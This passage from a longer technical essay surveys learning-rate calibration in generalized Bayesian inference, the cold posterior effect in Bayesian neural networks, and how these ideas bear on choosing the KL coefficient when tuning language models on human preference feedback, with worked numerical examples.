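For a quantile regression with 100 observations and 200 sets of weights, this took 1.1 seconds, compared with 53.5 seconds for Syring and Martin's original algorithm. Coverage was 97% and 96%. Sugasawa gives a heuristic argument for the method but no formal guarantee. With several parameters, the method calibrates their average coverage, so one interval can be too narrow if another is too wide. Sugasawa also extends it to grouped data, with a separate η for each group, pulled toward a common value when the group is small. However, η still can't vary across directions within the covariance matrix.

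### Correcting the posterior after sampling

Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, leave η alone and correct the draws afterwards, extending an adjustment that Shaby published in 2014. The analyst samples from the power posterior at any convenient η and computes the mean and covariance, C, of the draws. The analyst also estimates the sandwich covariance of the estimate, S, and then moves every draw:

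corrected draw = estimate + S^(1/2) C^(−1/2) (draw − mean of the draws).

With the 100 measurements and η = 1, C is 0.01 and S is 0.04, so the correction doubles each draw's distance from the center. At η = 0.25, the correction changes nothing. With several parameters, the matrices stretch the draws by different amounts in different directions, which no single η can do.

Tamano and Tomo prove that, in large samples, the corrected draws follow the same distribution for every η in a fixed range of positive values. They tested this with η from 0.01 to 100 on 200 simulated datasets with outliers and with observations in groups of five. As η rose, coverage fell from 100% to 10.5% without the correction but stayed between 96.5% and 97% with it. The corrected intervals' average width stayed at 0.19.

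These figures depend on what the intervals are supposed to contain. Tamano and Tomo generated the data with a coefficient of 2, but their analysis included a penalty that pulls the coefficient toward zero. With unlimited data, the estimate would settle at about 0.82, and coverage is measured against this penalized target. An interval of width 0.19 around 0.82 has correct coverage by this definition, even though it falls far short of 2.

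The correction can be computed from just one posterior sample and estimates of J and K. It assumes a fixed number of parameters, enough data for the normal approximations to hold, and a loss that is curved in every direction around the target. The resulting regions agree closely with non-Bayesian confidence regions computed from the sandwich covariance alone. In large samples, the width of the regions therefore comes from S, and the posterior mostly supplies a convenient set of draws.

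### What calibration could do for a reward model

A reward model is a large neural network and is unlikely to meet those conditions. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, had the same difficulty with a much smaller model, which tracks how the meanings of words change over time. A single fit could take hours, so they could not use methods that need hundreds of fits. The formulas of Holmes and Walker and of Lyddon and colleagues need only one fit, but Zafar and Nicholls could not accurately estimate the quantities these formulas require from sparse data with so many parameters. Instead, they lowered η to the smallest value at which the log-likelihood of the real data still looked typical of data simulated from the fitted model, using a 10% threshold. This improved predictions in all their examples,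 but they offer no guarantees and note that counterexamples are easy to construct.

Calibration is easier for a single pair of responses, where it can correct for repeated votes by the same rater, a common fault in preference data. Suppose 20 raters each compare A with B five times and always give the same answer, and 18 of them prefer A. The dataset contains 100 votes, 90 of them for A. The best-fitting score gap is log 9, or 2.2, and a model that treats the votes as independent gives it a standard error of 0.33. But there are only 20 independent judgments, so the correct standard error is 0.75 and the right η is 0.2. A bootstrap has to resample whole raters, because resampling individual votes would also treat them as independent. Tanaka's method has a version for such clusters, which adds up the losses within each cluster before computing the covariances.

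Developers usually tune on the best-fitting gap alone, so this correction matters only if they also use the uncertainty, for example by tuning on the lower end of the gap's 95% interval. The lower end is 1.54 with the naive standard error and 0.74 with the correct one. At β = 1, tuning on the lower end would multiply A's odds against B by 4.7 with the naive standard error and by 2.1 with the correct one, whereas tuning on the best-fitting gap would multiply them by 9.

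A calibrated η also doesn't measure how badly the model fits. For the earlier raters with circular preferences, the best Bradley–Terry fit is three equal scores. If each vote comes from a new rater and concerns a pair chosen at random, the loss has a squared slope of 1/4 in the score gap, whichever response wins, and a curvature of ½ × ½, also 1/4. J therefore equals K, and the right learning rate is 1, although no set of scores describes these votes. The right rate is also 1 when 60% of independent raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, because the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices exactly.

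## Does the learning rate still matter for prediction when data are plentiful?

A calibrated learning rate gives the right uncertainty about a parameter, but the choice of η may hardly matter to the many analysts who only want to predict the next observation. The earlier coin had a 60% chance of heads, but the analyst assumed the chance was either 20% or 80%. After 30 heads and 20 tails, the odds for 80% were about a million to one under ordinary Bayes and 58 to 1 at η ≈ 0.29. Yet the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is 80% under ordinary Bayes and 79% at η ≈ 0.29, both about 20 points too high.

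### Why predictions stop depending on η

McLatchie and colleagues prove that the predictions of power posteriors with different learning rates η approach one another as data accumulate, provided η stays between two fixed positive numbers. Their lemma compares the posterior predictive, which averages the model's predictions over the whole posterior, with the plug-in predictive, which uses only the best-fitting parameter. The posterior predictive approaches the plug-in predictive at every η in the range, so the posterior predictives also approach one another. Closeness here means a small total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A second lemma gives a similar result for KL divergence.

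The main conditions are that similar parameters make similar predictions and that the posterior concentrates around the pseudo-true parameter. The model doesn't have to be correct. (Bayesian neural networks never meet these conditions, so the lemma doesn't settle why powers above 1 often help them, which is the cold posterior effect.)

Suppose an analyst has n normally distributed measurements with a variance of 1 and a flat prior on their mean. With learning rate η, the posterior variance of the mean is 1/(ηn), and the predictive variance of the next measurement is 1 + 1/(ηn). With 100 measurements, lowering η from 2 to 0.5 doubles the posterior standard deviation, from 0.07 to 0.14. The 95% prediction interval only widens from ±1.96 to ±1.98, because most of the uncertainty about the next measurement is noise that η doesn't affect.

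McLatchie and colleagues simulated this case with 1,000 datasets, varying η from 0.01 to 100. The distance between the predictions and the truth was nearly flat in η above a threshold, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. For a flat prior, they also derive the expected KL divergence between the truth and the prediction:

½ log(1 + 1/(ηn)) + (1 + 1/n) / (2(1 + 1/(ηn))) − ½.

The table gives its values.

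| η | 10 observations | 100 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.749 | 0.0991 | 0.000074 |
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.0067 | 0.000050 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.0050 | 0.000050 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.000050 |

The best learning rate is always η = 1, since the model is correct, but with 100 observations its predictions are barely better than those at η = 100. At η = 0.01, predictions need far more data to become as accurate, because 100 observations count as one.

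When the model was wrong, the effect of η also faded as the sample grew. In one test, the data came from a Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal model. In another, a regression, half the outcomes did not depend on the covariates and clustered around zero. In both tests, though, the error leveled off above zero because even the best available model was wrong.

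A nearly flat curve has no clear minimum, so it is hard to choose η by predictive accuracy. McLatchie and colleagues tried leave-one-out cross-validation on the normal data, with a standard normal prior. In small samples this mostly gave either η = 0, which ignores the data, or an infinite η, which ignores the prior. Zero was less common in larger samples. If an infinite η has any chance of being chosen, the variance of the chosen η is infinite. This instability does little harm to predictions from large samples, but an analyst who reused the chosen η to compute credible intervals could get intervals of almost any width.

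Other checks on predictions can have the same weakness. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that the check Zafar and Nicholls used to choose η can't distinguish between learning rates in the Gaussian linear model at any sample size.

With few data, η does matter. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of heads and an analyst tosses it three times. All three tosses land tails about 6% of the time, and the plug-in predictive then gives heads zero probability. With a uniform prior, η = 1 gives heads a 20% chance and η = 0.5 gives it 29%. When McLatchie and colleagues simulated such data, some datasets still had a clearly best η at 100 observations. A small η also helped in small samples when the prior was accurate. These results fit Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments, where ordinary Bayes predicted badly at first but recovered with more data.

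Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026) cite the lemma in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* when they fix the learning rate at 1 in a method for comparing models. This shortcut is reasonable if every model's posterior has concentrated, but the number of observations alone doesn't guarantee that.

### Why more comparisons don't make β irrelevant

The same result doesn't apply to β, for two reasons, so developers still have to worry about the penalty even if they collect more comparisons.

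The first is that nothing accumulates. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, write ordinary Bayes as the minimization of

average loss per observation + (1/n) KL(q ‖ prior).

With a learning rate η, the weight on the divergence from the prior is 1/(ηn), where n is the number of observations. For any fixed η, this weight shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the prior eventually stops mattering. The tuning objective has a single reward function instead of the n observations, and the weight on its divergence is β, which does not depend on how many comparisons were used to learn the reward.

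The second reason is that a tuned model draws its responses directly from the posterior, π*, so any change in the sharpness of π* affects the responses users see. A statistician predicting the next measurement instead draws a parameter from the posterior and then adds the model's noise, which hides small changes in the posterior.

Suppose 88% of raters prefer response A to B, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The table compares a prediction of the next rater's vote with the tuned model's probability of giving A. The prediction uses a uniform prior on the share of raters who prefer A.

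| | 100 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next rater prefers A, η = 0.5 | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| Chance that the next rater prefers A, η = 1 | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| Tuned model gives A, β = 2 | 73% | 73% |
| Tuned model gives A, β = 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Tuned model gives A, β = 0.5 | 98% | 98% |

In tuning, 1/β limits how much the evidence can count. The closest statistical parallel is Miller and Dunson's method, which never lets the data count for more than α observations. McLatchie and colleagues point out that their lemma doesn't cover this method, because its posterior never concentrates. In the normal example with a flat prior, as the data grow, the expected divergence from the truth approaches 0.097 at α = 1 and 0.002 at α = 10, rather than zero.

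A developer could make evidence accumulate by shrinking β in proportion to 1/n. The tuned model would then converge on the response with the highest score, however small its lead. In the earlier example, that response is the polished answer with the invented fact.

The lemma can apply to the reward model's parameters, where comparisons accumulate. In the table, η stops affecting the predicted vote once there are enough votes. Developers who keep only the best-fitting scores are already using the plug-in predictive, so they should lose little accuracy by ignoring η on well-covered pairs. But a huge preference dataset can still contain only one or two votes on most pairs of responses. For those pairs the reward model has to generalize from other pairs, and three unanimous raters can skew its predictions much as three tails mislead the analyst with the coin.

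### Adjusting the prediction itself

When η no longer affects predictions, changing it can't correct them. In the earlier example of 100 measurements, the analyst assumed a variance of 1 when it was really 4. Setting η = 0.25 gives the credible interval for the average the correct coverage but hardly improves the prediction interval for the next measurement. If the data are normal, a 95% prediction interval contains that measurement only 67% of the time at η = 1 and 68% at η = 0.25. Lowering η to 0.0033 would make the prediction interval wide enough, but the 100 measurements would then carry the weight of a third of one measurement, and the posterior for the average would be almost nine times too wide. With more data, η would have to be even lower.

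Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, explain that the posterior ends up concentrated at the pseudo-true parameter, which leaves the analyst with one wrong distribution and nothing to adjust. They therefore put the power on the predictive density as well. What McLatchie and colleagues call the twice-tempered predictive is

f(y) ∝ ∫ p_θ(y)^η × (power posterior of θ at the same η) dθ.

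Raising a normal density with variance 1 to the power η and rescaling it gives a normal density with variance 1/η. In the example, η = 0.25 gives exactly the right predictive variance, which is 4 for the noise plus 0.04 for uncertainty about the average.

Wu and Martin consider this version but adopt a simpler one, which keeps the ordinary posterior and raises only the density to a power. Its variance in the example is 4.01. They accept the small error because more data reduce the effect of the posterior's incorrect width but not that of the density's incorrect shape. Their algorithm for tuning η draws bootstrap datasets, computes an upper prediction limit from each, and adjusts η until the desired share of the original observations falls below these limits. Tuning is faster with the simpler version because the posterior doesn't depend on η and needs to be computed only once for each bootstrap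 dataset.

When the assumed variance was 40% of the real one, the algorithm chose an average η of 0.40 with 400 observations, and its 95% limits had 95.1% coverage. A harder test fitted a gamma model to log-normal data, which have a heavier upper tail. The algorithm raised coverage of the 95% limits from 87.6% to 94.3%, but no single η corrected the whole distribution. The right η was about 0.67 for a 90% limit, 0.51 for a 95% limit and 0.32 for a 99% limit.

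For a tuned model, the equivalent step is to raise π* itself to a power. This is the cooling described earlier, and the power is chosen separately from β.

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* instead changes the objective from the average loss of individual parameters to the loss of their averaged prediction. For the coin with a 60% chance of heads, the new posterior would eventually put two-thirds of its weight on the 80% candidate and one-third on the 20% candidate, which together give heads a probability of exactly 60%. SafeBayes is designed to avoid such mixtures, but McLatchie and colleagues seek them because their goal is prediction, and they give up coherent updating to do so.

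### Inferring η from separate data

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, treat η as an unknown quantity with a prior of its own. They split the data into a training set, which gives the power posterior at each η, and a calibration set, which provides evidence about η. They combine the calibration data in two ways:

- The product method predicts each calibration observation separately from the training posterior and multiplies the probabilities. Its goal is good prediction.
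- The pooled method calculates the joint probability of the whole calibration set, assuming that a single unknown parameter generated all of it. Its goal is a posterior that gives high density to the pseudo-true parameter.

The two methods differ more as the calibration set grows. Under the product method, each observation is a new test of the same predictive distribution, so evidence about η accumulates and the width of its posterior shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of calibration observations. Under the pooled method, a large calibration set determines the pseudo-true parameter almost exactly. The only evidence about η is then the training posterior's density at that one value, so the posterior for η stays wide.

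In their normal example, the data have variance 1, the model assumes variance σ², and the mean has a standard normal prior. Suppose σ² = 1, so the model is correct, and the true mean is 0.5, but ten training observations average 1. Their formulas give a best η of 0.38 for the pooled method and 0.17 for the product method. Both are below 1 because giving this unlucky sample less weight moves the estimate toward the true mean. Even with unlimited calibration data, the pooled method favors 0.38 over 1 by a factor of only 1.35. The product method typically favors 0.17 over 1 by a factor of about 150 after 100 calibration observations and 22,000 after 200.

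The product method can also choose an infinite η. This happens when the model overestimates the noise and the training average is close to the truth, because the predictions are then already too wide and any uncertainty about the mean widens them further. With σ² = 2, a true mean of 0 and ten training observations, it happens with probability 84%. The pooled method almost never chooses an infinite η, because that would put the whole posterior on the training average, which is never exactly right. Both methods can choose η = 0 if the training average is far enough from the truth.

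This is consistent with the earlier lemma. Lee and colleagues hold the training set fixed while the calibration set grows, whereas the lemma concerns a growing training set, which weakens the product method's evidence about η. They also argue that many real problems have too many parameters for the large-sample result to be relevant.

Zafar and Nicholls studied one such problem, a model of changing word meanings with more than 5,500 parameters for the word "chair". Using a third of the data for calibration, the product method chose an η of about 0.25 for "bank", and its choices gave held-out text a higher probability than η = 1 did. The method was less successful at identifying which meaning a word had in each use. For "bug", it chose η = 0.3, which gave an error score of 0.330, compared with 0.300 at η = 1 and 0.265 at η = 0.4. The calibration had chosen η for how well the model predicted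 the surrounding words, rather than how well it identified whether "bug" meant an insect or a software fault.

A developer could try using the product method to choose β, and evidence about β would accumulate because π* stays sensitive to it. But if raters who reward flattery choose the calibration responses, the method would favor whichever β best reproduces the flattery, so the developer would need judgments more trustworthy than the original feedback.

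## Why do neural networks often predict better when evidence is counted more than once?

Advice on misspecified models usually favors a learning rate η below 1, which is also what SafeBayes tends to select. Bayesian neural networks often need the opposite. A neural network computes its predictions from a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and ordinary training looks for one good setting of them. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over all possible settings, and its prediction is the average over many settings drawn from that posterior. If the prior and the likelihood are right, no other method should predict better on average. But Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that these averages predicted worse than a single ordinary network until they sharpened the posterior:

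p_T(θ | data) ∝ [p(data | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T), with a temperature T below 1.

At temperature T = 0.1, every training example and the prior count ten times. The improvement in prediction at temperatures below 1 is called the cold posterior effect.

### The original experiments

Wenzel and colleagues tested two networks. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They trained a text classifier on 20,000 film reviews from the website IMDB to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

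The sampler draws from the posterior by adding noise to ordinary training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. With noise of the right size at every step, the weights keep moving and, over a long run, visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The noise is proportional to √T, so at T = 0 the procedure is ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the sampler went through the training data 1,500 times, and the final prediction was the average of the predictions from 27 networks saved along the way.

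At T = 1, the averaged networks classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, with a log-loss of 0.358. A single network from ordinary training classified 92.2% correctly. Accuracy and log-loss improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged networks did better than the single network. On the film reviews, accuracy at T = 1 was 82.0% and log-loss was 0.425. The best temperatures there were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

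In tests on small networks with data simulated from the model itself, the sampler agreed with a slower, more exact method, and T = 1 was best, as theory predicts. This suggests that a faulty sampler does not explain the effect. Averaging more networks would not have closed the gap either, since Wenzel and colleagues estimated that even an infinite number would lower the CIFAR-10 log-loss at T = 1 only to 0.341. They suspected the prior, a standard normal distribution on every weight, because networks drawn from it put almost all images into the same few classes, but changing its variance did not remove the effect.

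The effect was also less new than it looked. Several earlier papers had used temperatures far below 1 with little comment, and one had used such a temperature only because of a programming mistake.

### Sampling temperature and β

A cold posterior raises the prior to the same power as the likelihood, whereas lowering β only tempers, leaving the reference model alone. Lowering the sampling temperature τ, which users can often set when they request a response, is closer to cooling. Applied to whole responses, it gives

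π*(y)^(1/τ) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/τ) × exp(r(y)/(βτ)).

Sampling at temperature τ is therefore the same as cooling the reference model to τ and then tuning it with a KL coefficient of βτ.

Lowering β and lowering τ can have opposite effects. Suppose the reference model gives a common response a probability of 0.8 and a better one 0.2, and the better one scores one point higher. At β = 1 and τ = 1, the tuned model produces the better response 40% of the time. Halving β raises this to 65%. Halving τ lowers it to 32%, because the common response is still more probable and a lower τ favors the more probable response.

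In practice, software applies the sampling temperature to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which can give different results from applying it to whole responses. Suppose a model starts 60% of its responses with "Yes", followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and the other 40% with "No", always followed by the same continuation. At τ = 0.5, cooling token by token raises the chance of "Yes" to 69%. Cooling whole responses lowers it to 18%, because each full "Yes" response has a probability of only 6%, compared with 40% for the "No" response. The comparison with cold posteriors is exact only for whole responses, and even then the cooled distribution is over texts, whereas Wenzel and colleagues cooled a distribution over weights.

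### Labels that several people agreed on

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* argues that the likelihood understates how reliable benchmark labels are. The makers of these datasets left out ambiguous images. For CIFAR-10, they told student labelers that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly excluding one, and one of the makers then checked every label. For ImageNet, a larger dataset, several paid workers had to agree on an image before it was included.

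In the paper's simplified model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all choose the same label. If a network with weights θ gives label y a probability of p(y | x, θ) for one labeler, the probability that all S choose y is

p(y | x, θ)^S.

The usual likelihood has a power of 1 where it should have a power of S, so tempering at T = 1/S corrects it.

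Suppose three people all label an image "cat". One candidate network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, with "dog" as the only alternative. The usual likelihood counts the label once and favors the first network by a factor of 1.5, but the correct factor is 1.5³, or about 3.4. Most of this comes from the labelers' agreement. All three agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73 under the first network and 0.28 under the second, a factor of 2.6. Once we know that they agreed, learning that the label was "cat" contributes the remaining factor of 1.3.

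By the same reasoning, images the dataset's makers discarded are evidence against confident networks. Each disagreement favors the second network by a factor of 0.72/0.27, or about 2.7. Researchers rarely have the discarded images, so they leave this evidence out. For this reason, the paper doesn't predict that the best temperature will be exactly 1/S. In its simulations, the best power rose with S and roughly equaled it.

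The most direct test used Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 people classified each picture of a galaxy. The paper compared 12,500 random pictures with the 12,500 on which people agreed most, with 2,500 from each set used for training. Lowering the temperature cut the test error by about two thirds on the high-agreement pictures but by only about 20% on the random ones. Curation therefore seems to matter a great deal, but something else must cause the smaller effect on the random pictures.

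Another test used CIFAR-10 test images that had each been relabeled by about 50 people. Networks trained on a single label per image showed a strong cold posterior effect, and networks trained on all the labels showed almost none. This fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations. If the 50 people nearly all agree on an image, including all their labels is almost the same as raising the single-label likelihood to the power 50, which would also remove a cold posterior effect that had any of many other causes.

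The experiment with label noise is more informative. As more of the correct labels were replaced with wrong ones, the advantage of low temperatures disappeared, and then temperatures near 1 did better. Each label carries less information when more labels are wrong, and the best power fell accordingly.

### Altered copies of the training images

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, traced most of the effect to data augmentation. Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of each image, such as mirror images and shifted crops, so that the network learns to ignore such changes. They used Wenzel and colleagues' code to rerun the CIFAR-10 experiment with and without augmentation, and with two ways of normalizing the signals inside the network.

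| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log-loss, T = 1 | Log-loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling to T = 0.1 raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation but made both measures worse without it. The type of normalization did not change the direction of either effect.

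Izmailov and colleagues also sampled such networks, probably more accurately than anyone had before, using 512 specialized processors. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. Without augmentation and at T = 1, the averaged networks beat both a single ordinary network and an average of 50 separately trained ones, on two image datasets and on the film reviews. On the reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-loss of the temperatures they tried, from 0.03 to 10.

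One reason augmentation could matter is that the sampler in effect averages the log-likelihood over many altered copies of each image, so together they carry the weight of one image. Suppose a network that labels images "cat" or "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on an original photograph and 0.5 on a crop of it. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 for "cat" and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22 for "dog". These sum to 0.89, so they aren't the probabilities of any labeling process. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a lower temperature may be reasonable here, because augmentation in a sense adds data.

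This can't be the whole explanation. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, cites Nabarro and colleagues, who built a proper likelihood for augmented images and still found the effect. When Wenzel and colleagues ran their image network without augmentation or batch normalization, accuracy was 87.8% at T ≈ 0.02 and 87.1% at T = 1, with practically equal log-loss. Cooling helped much less than in their main experiment, but it didn't do the harm that Izmailov and colleagues found. On the film reviews, which involved no augmentation, the two groups got different results at T = 1. Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% accuracy using the original code with its default settings, compared with 82.0% in the first report.

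The best temperature also depends on the test data. Izmailov and colleagues found that all their methods classified clean images of handwritten digits about equally well. When they added noise to the test images, accuracy at T = 1 fell much faster than an ordinary network's, and cooling to T = 0.001 closed the gap.

### Several causes, one symptom

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the roles of curation, data-augmentation and the prior*, found that each of these three causes can produce the effect alone, so there is little reason to expect one explanation to fit every network.

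*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* attributes the improvement to how the likelihood treats label noise. In regression, an analyst can specify how noisy the observations are by setting a variance. The standard likelihood for classification has no such setting, so an analyst who knows that almost all the labels are correct can't include that knowledge in the model. Raising the likelihood to a power above 1 is a crude substitute. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 has two-thirds the likelihood of one that gives it 0.9, but at a power of 10 it has less than 2%. A likelihood that represents the noise level directly can achieve the same effect without being raised to a power.

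Zhang asks what these cases have in common and answers that the ordinary posterior underfits, which means that another posterior would have lower loss on both the training data and new data. The proof is short. Let λ be the power on the likelihood. The training loss, averaged over the posterior, changes with λ at the rate

−Var(log p(data | θ)),

where the variance is over the posterior. A variance can't be negative, so counting the evidence more always improves the fit to the training data, or at least never harms it. If it also improves predictions on new data, then the ordinary posterior was underfitting.

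By this definition every cold posterior effect is a case of underfitting, so the result doesn't identify the cause of either. Zhang points out that a wrong model can also overfit, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, and that a higher power then makes predictions worse. This corrects an inference many researchers had made, that the effect must show the model is wrong because Bayes is optimal for a correct model.

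The large number of weights could be one cause of underfitting. Suppose the negative log posterior is quadratic in d weights. A random draw from the posterior at temperature T then exceeds the minimum by Td/2 on average. For a network with five weights per training example, this is 2.5 per example at T = 1 and 0.25 at T = 0.1. Some of the excess comes from the prior, and the rest from a poorer fit to the data. Similarly, Izmailov and colleagues found that their individual samples fitted the training data worse than an ordinary network did. Averaging the samples' predictions made up for this on normal test images, but not on the noisy ones.

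Zhang also shows that a tempered posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood. In classification, the new likelihood is p^λ divided by its sum over all labels, and that sum multiplies the prior. With three labelers, the factor of 1.3 from the label "cat" would be part of the new likelihood, and the factor of 2.6 from the agreement would be part of the new prior. The new prior therefore favors networks that are confident about the training images. This is reasonable if somebody selected the images for being unambiguous, but otherwise it needs another justification.

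### When the approximation causes the effect

Most users of Bayesian neural networks don't have the compute for long sampling runs, so they rely on approximations. The most common one, mean-field variational inference, treats the weights as independent of one another. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that in linear regression this method overstates uncertainty for the predictions that usually matter, even when the prior and likelihood are exactly right. The method is better known for understating uncertainty.

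In a regression with two covariates that are always equal, either both 1 or both −1, predictions for new data of this kind depend only on the sum of the coefficients. The data determine the sum well but give no information about the difference, so the coefficients are negatively correlated in the exact posterior. With a noise variance of 1, a prior variance of 1 for each coefficient, and ten observations, the exact variance of the sum is 2/21, or 0.095. The approximation ignores this correlation and gives 2/11, or 0.18. Cooling multiplies the approximate variance by T, so T = 0.52 corrects it.

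If a new observation has covariates with opposite signs, its prediction depends on the difference between the coefficients. The exact variance is 2 but the approximate variance is still 0.18, so the right temperature is 11. Odgers and colleagues prove that the approximation always overestimates the variance when averaged over inputs like those in the training data. A low temperature therefore improves the approximation where the data lie and worsens it elsewhere.

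Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximate inference methods on three image datasets without data augmentation. They tried four priors, including some with much heavier tails than the normal distribution, and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, with three runs of each combination. The choice of method mattered much more than the choice of prior, which made little difference. Both mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect and had the lowest accuracy even at their best temperatures. The four methods that train a group of networks and push them apart were less sensitive to temperature, and the two of these that keep the networks' weights apart hardly responded to it. The remaining method, which fits a normal distribution around a single trained network, gave mixed results.

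All seven methods used the same curated images, so neither curation nor augmentation can explain the differences between them. The experiment is weaker evidence about priors in general. Cheng and colleagues fixed each prior's settings in advance, and they cite earlier work in which heavy-tailed priors weakened the effect under careful sampling but had little influence under a mean-field approximation. Plausibly, a rough approximation hides the prior's influence.

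### The effect in reinforcement learning

The Q-learning experiments in *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) also use no curation or augmentation. In Q-learning, an agent learns to predict the total future reward of each action it could take. In the Bayesian version, the agent draws a network from the posterior and acts for a while as if its predictions were correct, which makes it try actions whose value is uncertain. A posterior that is too narrow should therefore hurt the agent's performance, because it may never discover the best action.

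They tested temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on four simplified Atari games, averaging over 50 runs. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even in Breakout, where they had tuned the agent's other settings at T = 1. In Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, a group of networks trained at T = 0 also did better than the ordinary posterior.

The prior was part of the cause. Van der Vaart and colleagues looked at the weights of trained networks in 18 environments and found more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, improved the agent at T = 1. A prior fitted to weights from other environments improved it further and almost closed the gap with T = 0 in three of the four games. Neither change helped the agent much at T = 0.

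The likelihood was also wrong, because Bayesian Q-learning usually assumes that the agent's prediction errors follow a normal distribution, and statistical tests rejected this in all 19 environments. When the researchers gave the agent a likelihood fitted to the real errors in each game, T = 1 beat T = 0 in three games, and in the fourth the agent learned nothing. They conclude that an accurate likelihood removes the cold posterior effect. That seems too strong, because every agent with the fitted likelihood scored well below the agents with the normal one. The researchers acknowledge that the fitted likelihood is hard to optimize, and this may have hurt the agent at T = 0 more than the agent at T = 1.

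### When the power should be above or below 1

Cold posteriors and the case for discounting evidence follow from the same rule, though they appear to conflict. The power η should be below 1 when each observation is less informative than the model assumes, and above 1 when it is more informative. In the earlier example of 100 measurements, the analyst assumed a variance of 1 when it was really 4, so the right η was 0.25. If the real variance had been 0.25, the right η would have been 4.

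| Situation | What the model assumes | Right power |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk enters every coin toss twice | Every entry is a separate toss | 0.5 |
| Each rater votes five times, always the same way | Every vote is a separate judgment | 0.2 |
| Measurements have a variance of 4 | The variance is 1 | 0.25 |
| Measurements have a variance of 0.25 | The variance is 1 | 4 |
| Three people had to agree on each label | One person chose each label | 3, if the discarded items also count |

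Grünwald and van Ommen's regression is one of the cases where the best weight on the evidence is below 1. Their model used a single noise level, averaged over all the points, although some points had no noise. It therefore underestimated the noise at the points that did.

A temperature that works well in practice is harder to interpret than it appears from this table. It may be compensating for a mean-field approximation or an unsuitable prior, in which case it doesn't measure how informative the data are. Researchers also choose the temperature by testing predictions on held-out labels, which they assume are correct.

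That last condition matters for feedback tuning. A KL coefficient of 0.1 in Bradley–Terry units counts raters' preferences ten times, much as a temperature of 0.1 counts training labels, but the success of cold posteriors doesn't justify counting preferences this way. Counting labels more than once helped networks predict further labels from the same source. If raters favor flattery, a reward model with the same success would predict more accurately which flattering answer they will choose. The rule about information does apply to the reward model's own likelihood. Repeated votes from the same raters are a reason to raise that likelihood to a power below 1, and keeping only the comparisons on which raters agree is a reason to use a power above 1, so the two faults can offset each other.

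## What have alignment experiments found about the best KL coefficient?

Developers have mostly set β by trial and error, training several models with different coefficients and comparing the results using a judge they trust more than the reward. The best values in recent work range from zero to about 0.1, and much of the variation comes from factors that are not in the formula for π*.

### Holding a target divergence

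Two training runs with the same β can end at quite different divergences from the reference model if they start from different random seeds. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

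e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e).

If the target is 8 and the divergence is 12, the error is 0.5. The limit reduces this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. After 35 such updates, β would have doubled.

Unlike a fixed β, a target divergence doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, because the controller would eventually double β if every score doubled. But the developer still has to choose the target.

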